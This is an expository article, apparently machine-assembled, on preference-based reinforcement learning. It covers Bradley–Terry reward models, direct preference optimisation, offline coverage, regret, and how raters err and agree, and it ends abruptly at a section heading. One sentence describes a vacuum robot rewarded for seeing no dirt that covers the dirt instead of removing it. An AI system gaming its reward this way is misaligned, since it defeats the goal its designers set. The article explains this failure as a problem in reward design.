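# Preference-based reinforcement learning with unreliable raters and incomplete offline data

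## What is learned from comparisons, and how is success measured?

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from comparisons between examples of behaviour. A rater, either a person or another model, compares two attempts at a task, such as a robot crossing a room, and picks the better one. From many such comparisons, the program either estimates what the task rewards or directly learns behaviour that raters would prefer. Raters are sometimes careless or wrong, and the recorded attempts often leave out things that a good program would do, so much of the research studies how much a program can still learn under those conditions.

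*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) credits Akrour and Cheng, each with colleagues, with independently introducing preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Early work was limited to small problems with hand-coded features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to deep neural networks. Raters compared video clips one to two seconds long, and with about 700 answers per task, simulated robots performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. With 900 answers, given in under an hour, raters taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward. In the same year, *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) described the older algorithms in a common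 framework. The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) came later. It first meant the same thing as preference-based reinforcement learning, but Kaufmann and colleagues also use it for learning from scores, corrections and comments in ordinary language.

### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the program finds itself in a state (where a vehicle is, say), picks an action (a turn) and arrives in a new state. The transition dynamics are the probabilities behind that last move: $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its trajectory is the sequence of states and actions along the way, $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$ for an episode of $H$ steps. Each step carries a reward $r(s,a)$, a number, and the return of a trajectory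 is the total:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h).$$

Many authors give later rewards less weight, but the calculations here weight all rewards equally. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action in each state. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the randomness in the policy and the dynamics.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a town by three routes, with returns of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 per trip. Nobody ever sent it down the third route, so its logs contain only trips along the first two. The program isn't given the returns. It has only the logs and a rater's answers about which of two logged trips was better.

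### Why people compare and do not score

Ordinary reinforcement learning requires someone to specify a reward, and Wirth and colleagues list four problems with this. A vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera detects no dirt may cover the dirt instead of removing it. A reward often has to both define the goal and guide the learner towards it, and these roles are hard to balance. Some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a cancer-treatment problem, should count as infinitely bad, but standard algorithms can't handle infinite rewards, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite value. When several aims compete, someone must decide in advance how to weigh them against each other, often without knowing the right weights.

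Comparisons avoid much of this, though scores out of ten might too. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because they found it much easier for people to be consistent when comparing than when scoring. They also tested how the choice affects learning by fitting the reward to each clip's true total reward instead of to comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that predicting them was a hard regression problem. On Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. The case for comparisons therefore rests mainly on people being able to make them more consistently, and less on any general advantage for the algorithm.

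Demonstrations are another option, but they require somebody who can perform the task, and few people can steer a one-legged robot through a backflip.

What the rater compares also matters. Wirth and colleagues point out that to judge between two actions in one state, a rater has to foresee the long-run outcome of each. Whole trajectories are easier to compare because the rater can see the outcome, but the algorithm must then work out which of the many steps deserved the credit. Short clips are a compromise. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, and they settled on the shortest clips that raters could understand without first having to work out the situation.

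### From answers to a reward model

To learn from answers that are sometimes wrong, one needs an assumption about how returns produce answers. Nearly everyone in the field starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring one trajectory a logistic function of the difference in return:

$$\Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

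The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferable to, in the rater's answer". Kaufmann and colleagues write the formula without $\beta$. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) includes $\beta$ as the rater's deliberateness, or how consistently the rater follows their own judgement. It uses a separate parameter for how well the rater knows the true reward. At $\beta = 0$, every answer is a coin flip. When $\beta$ is large, the rater almost always picks the trajectory they think is better.

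The returns of the first two routes differ by 0.4. If two raters both know the true returns, the one with $\beta = 5$ prefers the second route with probability $\sigma(2.0)$, or 88%, and the one with $\beta = 1$ prefers it with probability $\sigma(0.4)$, or 60%. Wider gaps are easier to judge, so if the logs also held the third route, these raters would prefer it to the first 98% and 69% of the time.

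A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that assigns an estimated reward to states and actions and hence an estimated return $\hat R(\tau)$ to any trajectory. Maximum likelihood picks the reward model under which the recorded answers were most probable. In practice this means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat R) = -\sum_{(\tau^+,\,\tau^-)} \log \sigma\big(\hat R(\tau^+) - \hat R(\tau^-)\big),$$

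where $\tau^+$ is the winner of each comparison and $\tau^-$ the loser. If the model puts the winner 2.0 ahead, that comparison adds 0.13 to the loss. If it puts the winner 2.0 behind, the comparison adds 2.13. One confidently contradicted label thus weighs about as much as seventeen confidently matched ones, which is a reason to worry about wrong labels.

Suppose the rater with $\beta = 5$ compares the first two routes 100 times and prefers the second in 88 of them. The loss is lowest where $\sigma(\hat R_2 - \hat R_1) = 0.88$, which gives an estimated difference of $\log(88/12)$, or about 2.0. This is about five times the true difference of 0.4 because the loss does not include $\beta$, so the fit recovers $\beta$ times the true difference. Answers about a single pair therefore cannot distinguish a careful rater comparing routes with a small difference from a careless rater comparing routes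 with a large one.

### What more comparisons cannot settle

If 10 is added to the return of every route, the returns become 10.6, 11.0 and 11.4, but the differences between them stay the same. The probability of every possible answer therefore stays the same too, so no number of comparisons can determine the added constant. Christiano and colleagues set it by shifting the fitted rewards to an average of zero.

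The constant does no harm when choosing a route, because it doesn't change which route is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) generalises this into a test under which an ambiguity in the reward is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses a similar standard, under which a preference model is identifiable if an infinite and exhaustive set of its answers is enough to infer a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one, even if the two functions differ.

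Comparisons of whole trips may also leave unclear how the return is divided along a route. If the second route has two legs, the comparisons do not reveal whether the legs are worth 0.5 each or 0.9 and 0.1, unless the same legs appear in other trips. This ambiguity is also harmless for a robot that only has to pick a route at the depot.

Adding a constant to the reward can change which behavior is best when episodes vary in length. If raters compare clips of equal length, adding 1 to the reward for every step doesn't change their answers. But it adds 30 to the total reward for a thirty-step trip and only 10 for a ten-step trip, so a robot trained on this reward has an incentive to take longer. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments because an episode that ends when the robot falls over gives away part of the task, but the change also prevents this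 problem.

The test of Skalse and colleagues fails on the third route. If the data compare only the first two routes, a reward model that assigns the third 1.4 fits the answers as well as one that assigns it minus 3, but the two models recommend different routes. Without new data, the only solution is an assumption that links the routes, such as that the reward depends on distance and road surface in the same way everywhere. If that assumption is right, logs from two routes provide information about a third.

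### Two ways to a policy

Once a reward model exists, the obvious next step is to run ordinary reinforcement learning against it. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, three processes ran at the same time: the policy produced trajectories and improved on the current estimated reward, the system sent pairs of clips from those trajectories to raters, and the reward model was continually fitted to all the answers so far. Kaufmann and colleagues see advantages in keeping the reward model separate, because it can be tested by itself and the policy can keep training on trajectories that no rater has seen. The drawback is that the policy can exploit any error in the reward model.

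The alternative is to train the policy on the comparisons directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out how to do this for language models, where the state is a prompt $x$ and the whole response $y$ counts as one action. They start from the objective that people were already using, which is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage of training:

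$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty. (Rafailov and colleagues call this weight $\beta$; it has nothing to do with a rater's deliberateness.) The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\kappa}.$$

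Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To compute it one would have to sum over every possible response, which is hopeless. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \kappa \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \kappa \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it is exactly the kind of constant that the Bradley–Terry model ignores, and it cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$:

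$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\kappa \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \kappa \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with a stronger adjustment when the policy currently ranks the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model could degenerate. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the method's practical appeal is that it needs neither a separate reward-modelling stage nor the reinforcement learning that follows it.

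Direct training also works outside language. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the likelihood of a trajectory as the product of the policy's action probabilities, $\pi(\tau) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, and models the rater's answer as

$$\Pr(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-) = \frac{\pi(\tau^+)^{\alpha}}{\pi(\tau^+)^{\alpha} + \pi(\tau^-)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

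The loss is again the negative logarithm of this probability. It has the same form as the DPO loss when the reference policy makes both trajectories equally likely, with $\alpha$ in place of $\kappa$.

Neither method supplies the information missing from the robot's logs. Suppose the reference policy picks each route a third of the time, $\kappa = 1$, and the rater has $\beta = 5$. With enough comparisons, DPO yields a policy that takes the second route about 7.4 times as often as the first. The third route doesn't appear in the loss, so a policy that takes it half the time and one that almost never takes it can fit the rater's answers equally well.

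### Old data, new data and two kinds of regret

The logs and the answers about them are offline data because they existed before learning began. The earlier policy that produced the trips is called the behaviour policy. Online data is collected during learning, when the program chooses what to try and then asks the rater about it. For example, the program could send the robot down the third route and ask how the trip compared with yesterday's. Coverage is the extent to which the offline data contains what a given policy would visit, and poor coverage can lead to bad results. When Christiano and colleagues used only answers from the beginning of training, the program performed badly. On the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies.

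Agnihotri and colleagues combine offline and online learning. Their learner starts from an offline set of comparisons, then runs a fixed number of online episodes. In each episode, it collects two new trajectories and asks the rater to compare them. After the last episode, it outputs a single policy.

One can measure the success of such a learner in two ways. Simple regret is the shortfall in expected return of the policy delivered at the end:

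$$\text{simple regret} = \mathbb{E}\,[R(\tau^*) - R(\tau)],$$

where $\tau^*$ comes from the best policy and $\tau$ from the delivered one. A robot that ends up on the second route has a simple regret of $1.4 - 1.0 = 0.4$. Cumulative regret adds up the shortfalls of everything tried during learning. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, count both trajectories in each comparison, so ten episodes that each compare the first route with the second cost $10 \times (0.8 + 0.4) = 12$, whatever the robot does afterwards.

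Whether to minimise cumulative or simple regret depends on how much poor choices matter during the trials. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) gives an example of each case. When doctors test treatments for a severe disease, every poor choice harms a patient, so cumulative regret is the right target. A cosmetics firm that tests several formulas for a cream before selling one cares mainly about the quality of the final product, so simple regret fits better. For the robot, the choice depends on whether the practice trips carry real parcels. Agnihotri and colleagues choose simple regret, arguing that people who evaluate a language model mostly judge the finished system.

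Minimizing cumulative regret conflicts with minimizing simple regret. Bubeck and colleagues proved this for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks from a fixed set of options and sees a numerical reward each time. The tighter the guarantee on cumulative regret, the larger the learner's simple regret may be. A learner with low cumulative regret tries the poor options only about $\log n$ times in $n$ rounds, so it has few chances to discover that an option only looked poor. Its simple regret then shrinks at best like a power of $n$, while trying every option equally often makes simple regret shrink exponentially. These rates apply to long runs, and Bubeck and colleagues also show that for small and moderate $n$, methods built for cumulative regret can still achieve lower simple regret.

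Several of the methods that choose new comparisons are Bayesian, meaning they represent uncertainty as probabilities. The prior is a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, here the rewards and the dynamics, before the data comes in. Reweighting each possibility by how well it predicts the data gives the posterior. If the prior treats the three routes as unrelated, even a thousand comparisons between the first two do not change the distribution for the third.

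The robot faces two separate difficulties, which are that labels can be wrong and that the best route was never logged. The rater with $\beta = 1$ gives the wrong answer about the first two routes 40% of the time, and a program that relied on one such answer might choose the first route, with a simple regret of 0.8. Asking again helps if the errors are independent, and the majority of 101 answers from this rater is right about 98% of the time. If the rater sincerely believes the first route is better, though, more answers only reinforce the mistake. Even a perfect rater can't help with the missing route while the questions cover only the first two. A program that keeps to the logged routes loses 0.4. Choosing the third route would do well in this town, but in a town where that route is worth 0.1, the same choice loses 0.9.

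## In what ways do raters err, and how often?

Besides being careless or holding mistaken beliefs, raters can choose the wrong label because they press the wrong button, are misled by a feature of the pair shown, see only part of what happened, or want to deceive. Collecting more labels from the same rater corrects only some of these errors.

### Mistakes that repetition removes

Repeated questions average out the errors of a careless rater, one with a low deliberateness $\beta$, but the price rises steeply as the gap in return $\Delta$ between the two trajectories narrows. For small gaps the rater beats a coin by only about $\beta\Delta/4$, and a majority vote needs roughly

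$$n \approx \frac{10.8}{(\beta\Delta)^2}$$

independent answers to be right 95% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, that means about 68 answers to settle the gap of 0.4 between the first two routes, and about 270 if the gap were 0.2. People also remember what they said last time, so their repeats are rarely independent.

Some inconsistency is useful, though. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues give the example of a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, against a sure 0. A rater who compares the outcomes without error prefers winning to the sure 0 and the sure 0 to losing. The rater would give the same answers if the prize were 9, even though the gamble is worth taking at 11 and not at 9, because perfectly consistent answers reveal only the order of the outcomes. A rater who sometimes errs, and does so more often when two outcomes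 are close in value, also reveals how far apart the outcomes are.

Random flips are a different kind of noise. A slipped finger or a recording fault reverses the label with probability $\epsilon$, however wide the gap. If the rater intends to prefer $\tau_1$ with probability $p$, the data show that preference with probability

$$(1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon\,(1-p) = \epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)\,p.$$

Repetition removes these errors too, as long as the flips are independent and $\epsilon$ is below one half. Flips differ from a low $\beta$ in their effect on easy pairs. The rater with $\beta = 5$ prefers the third route to the first 98% of the time, but a flip rate of 0.1 lowers the recorded share to 89%, and it cannot exceed 90% however wide the gap is.

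The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent such a ceiling. Suppose a rater always picks the better route, but each label has a 10% chance of being flipped. The better route in every pair is then preferred 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.2 under the model. If the second route beats the first by 2.2 and the third beats the second by 2.2, the third should beat the first by 4.4, but the data again give 2.2.

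### Mistakes that repetition reinforces

Agnihotri and colleagues model mistaken beliefs with their second parameter, the knowledgeability $\lambda$. They write a trajectory's return as $\langle \phi(\tau), \theta\rangle$, where $\phi(\tau)$ lists the trajectory's features and $\theta$ holds the true weight of each. The rater has weights of their own, drawn around the true ones, and answers by those:

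$$\vartheta \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\theta,\; I/\lambda^2\right), \qquad \Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,\langle \phi(\tau_1) - \phi(\tau_2),\, \vartheta\rangle\big).$$

The error in each weight has a standard deviation of $1/\lambda$. If each route counts as one feature, the gap a rater perceives between the first two routes has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 2$, about 29% of raters therefore believe the first route is better. A highly deliberate rater from that group gives the wrong answer almost every time the comparison is repeated. Collecting more labels from this rater gives a more precise estimate of $\vartheta$ but no further information about $\theta$.

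Asking more people helps if their errors are independent, but it doesn't correct a misconception they all share. Pooling their answers can also make confident people with wrong ideas look like one careless person who knows the truth, which makes competence hard to estimate. For example, if many raters with $\beta = 5$ and $\lambda = 2$ each compare the first two routes once, about 70% choose the second. A single, well-informed rater with a $\beta$ of about 2 would choose it at the same rate over many answers.

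The same parameter, $\lambda$, can apply even when raters make no errors. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) considers a system that learned from the general population and now has to suit one user. There $\lambda$ measures how closely the population's tastes match that user's, and the old labels may accurately reflect the population's tastes even where the user's differ.

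The flip rate can also depend on the pair shown, so it becomes a function $\epsilon(\tau_1, \tau_2)$. For example, raters might favour trips filmed in daylight. Repeated labels still help on pairs where the flip rate is below one half, but where it is higher, the majority settles on the wrong answer. Because these errors follow a pattern, a reward model can learn to reward daylight as if it were part of the task. Later experiments therefore treat such noise separately from random flips.

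A rater with a partial view judges only what they can see. If $o(\tau)$ is the visible part of a trajectory, the model becomes

$$\Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(o(\tau_1)) - R(o(\tau_2))]\big).$$

If the camera didn't record the parcel falling off the robot, watching the same footage a hundred more times won't reveal the fall, but footage from a second camera might.

A rater who knows the returns and wants to mislead reverses the preferences, answering with probability $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, and each further label makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. Once someone notices the reversal, it is easy to correct by swapping every label. A rater who lies only about the few pairs that decide the policy is more dangerous, because honest answers on the other pairs make the rater look reliable.

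### The simulated raters of B-Pref

Experiments with people are slow, and researchers can't look up the reward inside a person's head to see which answers were wrong. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore wrote a program that imitates flawed raters. It knows the benchmark's true reward and handles each pair of clips in a fixed order. If even the better clip has a total reward below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it discards the pair. If the totals differ by less than $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it declares a tie. Otherwise it draws an answer from the Bradley–Terry model with deliberateness $\beta$, and it finally reverses that answer with probability $\epsilon$. In the Bradley–Terry step, a discount $\gamma$ can give the early part of a clip less weight:

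$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

Six standard raters come out of this, five of which change one setting of the perfect rater.

| Rater | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$, both thresholds 0 | Picks the clip with more reward |
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | Is inconsistent, mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Reverses one answer in ten |
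| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ | Refuses pairs in which both clips are poor |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ | Calls close pairs a tie |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Gives most weight to the end of the clip |

(The appendix of *B-Pref* prints $\epsilon = 0$ for the Mistake rater. That would make it identical to the Oracle, so it is presumably a misprint for the 0.1 in the main text.)

Of the raters in the set, the myopic one comes closest to having a partial view. Clips in the two walking tasks last 50 steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the last ten steps carry 65% of the weight, and the first step carries about 0.5% as much weight as the last.

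The two thresholds change during training. Because reward scales differ between tasks, Lee and colleagues set each threshold to 10% of the current policy's average reward over the length of a clip. If a policy earns 600 in an episode of 1,000 steps, it averages 30 over a 50-step clip, and the Equal rater calls a tie whenever two clips differ by less than 3. Once the policy earns 900, the margin is 4.5, so the rater distinguishes less finely between clips as the policy improves.

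$\beta$ stays at 1 in every task, with no such adjustment. The "Stoc" rater therefore answers correctly 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and 99% of the time when it is 5. It errs often in tasks with small rewards and rarely in tasks with large ones, which makes its results hard to compare across tasks.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal raters and often did badly with Stoc and Mistake. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, ties and skipped pairs worked better than perfect labels. This is probably because the Oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost the same, which trains the reward model to treat a trivial difference as a firm preference.

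These raters became a common test. *RIME* (2024), which proposes a method for noisy preferences, defines its scripted raters by the same rules. But the six raters cover a narrow range of errors. None models a mistaken idea of the reward or deliberate reversal of answers, and except for the myopic rater, their errors depend only on how much reward the clips contain. Testing a method on all six therefore shows how it handles carelessness and short attention, but not how it handles sincere misconceptions.

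### Raters who judge decisions

All of these models assume that a rater adds up the reward in each clip. Knox and colleagues think that people instead ask how well the robot was choosing. They measure this by a clip's regret, which is a property of a single clip, unlike the simple and cumulative regret of a learner. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best return obtainable from state $s$ onwards. When chance plays no part in the dynamics, the regret of a clip is

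$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[R(\tau) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big],$$

and the rater prefers $\tau_1$ with probability $\sigma\big(\text{regret}(\tau_2) - \text{regret}(\tau_1)\big)$. A clip of faultless decisions has zero regret even if it contains little reward. Where chance matters, a second version of the formula removes luck, so that buying a lottery ticket remains a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

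One of their examples compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. The first ends just before the car hits the wall, and the second shows the car escaping with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because the scrape has been penalised and the crash hasn't happened yet.

The delivery robot can produce the same conflict. Suppose two clips both start at the depot. In the first, the robot has collected 0.3, with 0.3 still to come; in the second, it has collected 0.2, with 0.8 still to come. The first clip has the higher summed reward. The best return from the depot is 1.4, so the regrets are 0.8 and 0.4, and a rater who judges by regret with $\beta = 5$ prefers the second clip 88% of the time. Anyone who checked these answers against summed reward would record an 88% error rate for a rater who had correctly identified the better route, and asking the rater again wouldn't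 lower that rate.

The two accounts disagree about clips that show only part of a trip. They give identical predictions if the clips are complete trips from the same start and outcomes don't depend on chance.

To see which account fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each step had a small cost that depended on the road surface. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

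Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, subjects still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position (a rank correlation of at least 0.3). On held-out answers the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Those losses correspond to giving the subject's actual answer a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret wins, then, but even the better model predicts individual answers poorly. (The data include "same" answers, on which neither model can do better than 0.69, so not all of the remaining loss is error.)

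The choice of model also affected the policies learned from these answers. The regret model reached near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model when training sets were small, but both reached it when the sets were large. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without it, so the test favoured that model.

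The evidence comes from one small game whose reward the subjects had just been taught. The regret account assumes that raters can recognise a good decision. The designers deliberately made the best moves hard to work out to test this assumption, but someone judging a surgical robot or a legal argument may find good decisions much harder to recognise. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people answer by regret but the learner assumes they answer by summed reward. The function the learner fits is then an estimate of the optimal advantage, which is how much each action loses compared with the best one available.

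### How often raters agree

The true reward of a chatbot's reply is unknown, so studies of language models usually report how often raters agree. In *TaP* (2025), raters compared pairs of responses to 300 prompts, and human raters agreed with one another in nearly 80% of cases. If two raters share a standard and each errs independently at rate $\epsilon$, they agree with probability $(1-\epsilon)^2 + \epsilon^2$. Under these assumptions, 80% agreement implies an error rate of about 11%, close to the 10% that Lee and colleagues gave their Mistake rater.

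That conversion overestimates raters' accuracy if they make the same mistakes and underestimates it if they want different things. In *TaP*, language models acting as raters agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, and with people up to 90.33% of the time. Models with similar training may well share mistakes, so their higher agreement does not show that they judge better.

The way ties are counted can greatly change the measured disagreement rate. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), one person and one model compared 100 pairs of explanations, and the person could answer that the two were equally good. They gave the same answer on 64 pairs and chose opposite winners on 3. On the other 33, one reported a difference where the other reported little or none. The disagreement rate is 36% if all differing answers count, but 3% if only opposite winners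 do.

Agreement rates also depend on how often each label is used. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four model judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether the source documents supported a response. But they labelled 86% of responses "fully supported", and two judges assigning labels at random in that proportion would agree at least 74% of the time. The judges were therefore at most about 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. When two responses are compared in random order, chance is 50%, so the 80% in *TaP* is 60% of the way.

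Unanimity is rarer in larger panels. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled every conversation turn, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. Five independent raters with an 11% error rate would agree unanimously on 55% of questions with two possible answers. This task had more than two possible labels, so the lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean the raters were worse.

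Disagreement also varies across items, so a single flip rate cannot describe it. In that study, how well a model judge matched the winning human label depended heavily on how much the five people agreed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human labels per response and found that model ratings tracked human ratings much less closely where people disagreed. People may disagree because an item is hard or because they care about different things. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) treats the spread of answers as something to predict instead of noise around one correct label. In the work on *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, some preferences remained ill-defined or specific to the person even when raters had detailed instructions, so an error rate has no clear meaning for those pairs.

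### When most labels contradict the reward

Robot benchmarks have a written reward, so researchers can check human labels against it. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, did this for two datasets from the Adroit benchmark in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen. Human labels contradicted the reward in 60% of cases in the pen-human dataset and 55% in pen-cloned. They describe the labels as exceptionally noisy.

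Ordinary noise can't easily produce such figures. A rater who answers at random contradicts the reward half the time, and being less deliberate can't raise a rater's expected rate above that. Random flips can do so only if they affect more than half the labels. If the true rate is 60%, the labels are systematically related to the reward in the wrong direction, and swapping every label would lower the rate to 40%.

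The sampling error could be large, because Yang and colleagues do not report how many labels their noise analysis used. With 100 labels, coin flips would produce at least 55 contradictions about 18% of the time and at least 60 about 3% of the time. With 1,000 labels, a rate of at least 55% would occur by chance less than once in a thousand. They also do not report how they treated ties, which could inflate the rates if an answer of "equal" counted as a contradiction whenever the rewards differed slightly.

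If the rates are real, the more plausible explanation is that raters used a different criterion from the summed reward. A rater may prefer a clip in which the hand recovers a badly held pen, while the summed reward is higher for a clip in which the pen started in a good position and drifted. Knox and colleagues describe this conflict between decisions and outcomes. A partial view of the hand or a mix-up in recording which clip was on the left would also explain the rates. Nobody has published a test that distinguishes these explanations on the Adroit labels.

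Policies trained on these labels scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but that may not mean the raters were accurate. The method of Yang and colleagues scored 70 on pen-human and 89 on pen-cloned, and an older method, DPPO, scored 76 and 75. On the pen tasks, the method of Yang and colleagues also includes a term that rewards imitating the logged behaviour, so a policy could score well by copying competent logs even if the labels were wrong. Offline learning can also succeed with wrong rewards because it keeps the policy close to the data. Yang and colleagues cite this problem, known as the survival instinct, as their reason for running their main experiments on another benchmark. A run with randomly shuffled labels on the pen data would show how much the labels contributed.

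One study flipped labels at random on the four-legged robot. As the flip rate approached 50%, every method got worse and the study's own method lost much of its lead. The researchers conclude that label quality limits their Adroit results. The experiment shows that uninformative labels do harm, but random flips are a poor model of human raters, who may be consistently following a different standard.

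Repeating some of the Adroit questions would help explain why raters disagreed with the benchmark's reward. If the same people changed their answers from one day to the next, carelessness would be the most likely cause. If they kept their answers and other raters independently gave the same ones, the benchmark's reward would be the wrong measure of what those people wanted.

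## Can a rater's competence be estimated from the comparisons?

Asking a rater the same question twice tests their deliberateness $\beta$ but not their knowledgeability $\lambda$, which describes how close their own weights $\vartheta$ are to the true weights $\theta$. A single rater's answers carry some information about $\beta$ but practically none about $\lambda$. With several raters, we can estimate each rater's accuracy, provided they don't all make the same mistakes.

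### What one rater's answers determine

A rater's answers depend on $\beta$ and $\vartheta$ only through the product $\beta\vartheta$, so doubling $\beta$ and halving every weight does not affect them. A value of $\beta$ is therefore meaningful only once the scale of the weights is fixed, for example by giving $\vartheta$ a length of one.

Knowing a true return is not enough to determine the scale. Suppose the robot's operator has measured the gap between the first two routes as 0.4, and the rater prefers the second route 88% of the time. Then $\beta = 5$ if the rater also thinks the gap is 0.4, but $\beta = 10$ if the rater thinks it is 0.2. A prior helps a little, but with a standard normal prior on each of four weights, the length of $\vartheta$ is typically 1.9, give or take 0.7, so $\beta$ remains uncertain by roughly a third even with unlimited answers.

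Estimating $\lambda$ is harder, because one rater supplies only one draw of $\vartheta$. Agnihotri and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper that $\lambda$ is "not quite 'estimable'". They argue that the variance of an estimate could be infinite even for someone who knew both $\theta$ and $\vartheta$. That is right with one or two features, but each feature supplies a separate error, so with many features such a person could estimate $\lambda$ well. The main obstacle is that nobody knows $\theta$. If the true weights have a standard normal prior, each component of $\beta\vartheta$ has variance $\beta^2(1 + 1/\lambda^2)$. A rater with $\beta = 5$ and $\lambda = 1$ is then indistinguishable from a perfectly informed rater with $\beta \approx 7.1$.

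Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of estimating $\beta$. The first is maximum likelihood, which picks the $\beta$ that makes the recorded answers most probable. They estimate $\beta$ separately from the weights because fitting both together makes the loss non-convex, so a search can settle on a poor solution. The second method sets $\hat\beta = c/\mathcal{H}$, where $c$ is a constant that the user chooses and $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the actions in the offline data, a measure of how evenly the data spreads over them. The idea is that a careless rater spreads wins more evenly.

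The entropy estimate is crude. Suppose the rater compares the first two routes many times and $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the winners. If $c$ makes the estimate correct for a rater with $\beta = 5$, the estimate is 2.7 for a rater with $\beta = 1$ and 2.6 for someone tossing a coin. If $\mathcal{H}$ is instead the entropy of all the actions shown, including the losers, and the pairs were chosen at random, it contains no information about the rater.

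The test used ten actions and only 20 offline comparisons. Both estimates led to worse results than the true $\beta$ but better results than ignoring the offline data. The simulated rater had $\lambda = 10{,}000$, which means it had essentially no misconceptions about the reward, so the test covers only carelessness.

### The floor under one rater's labels

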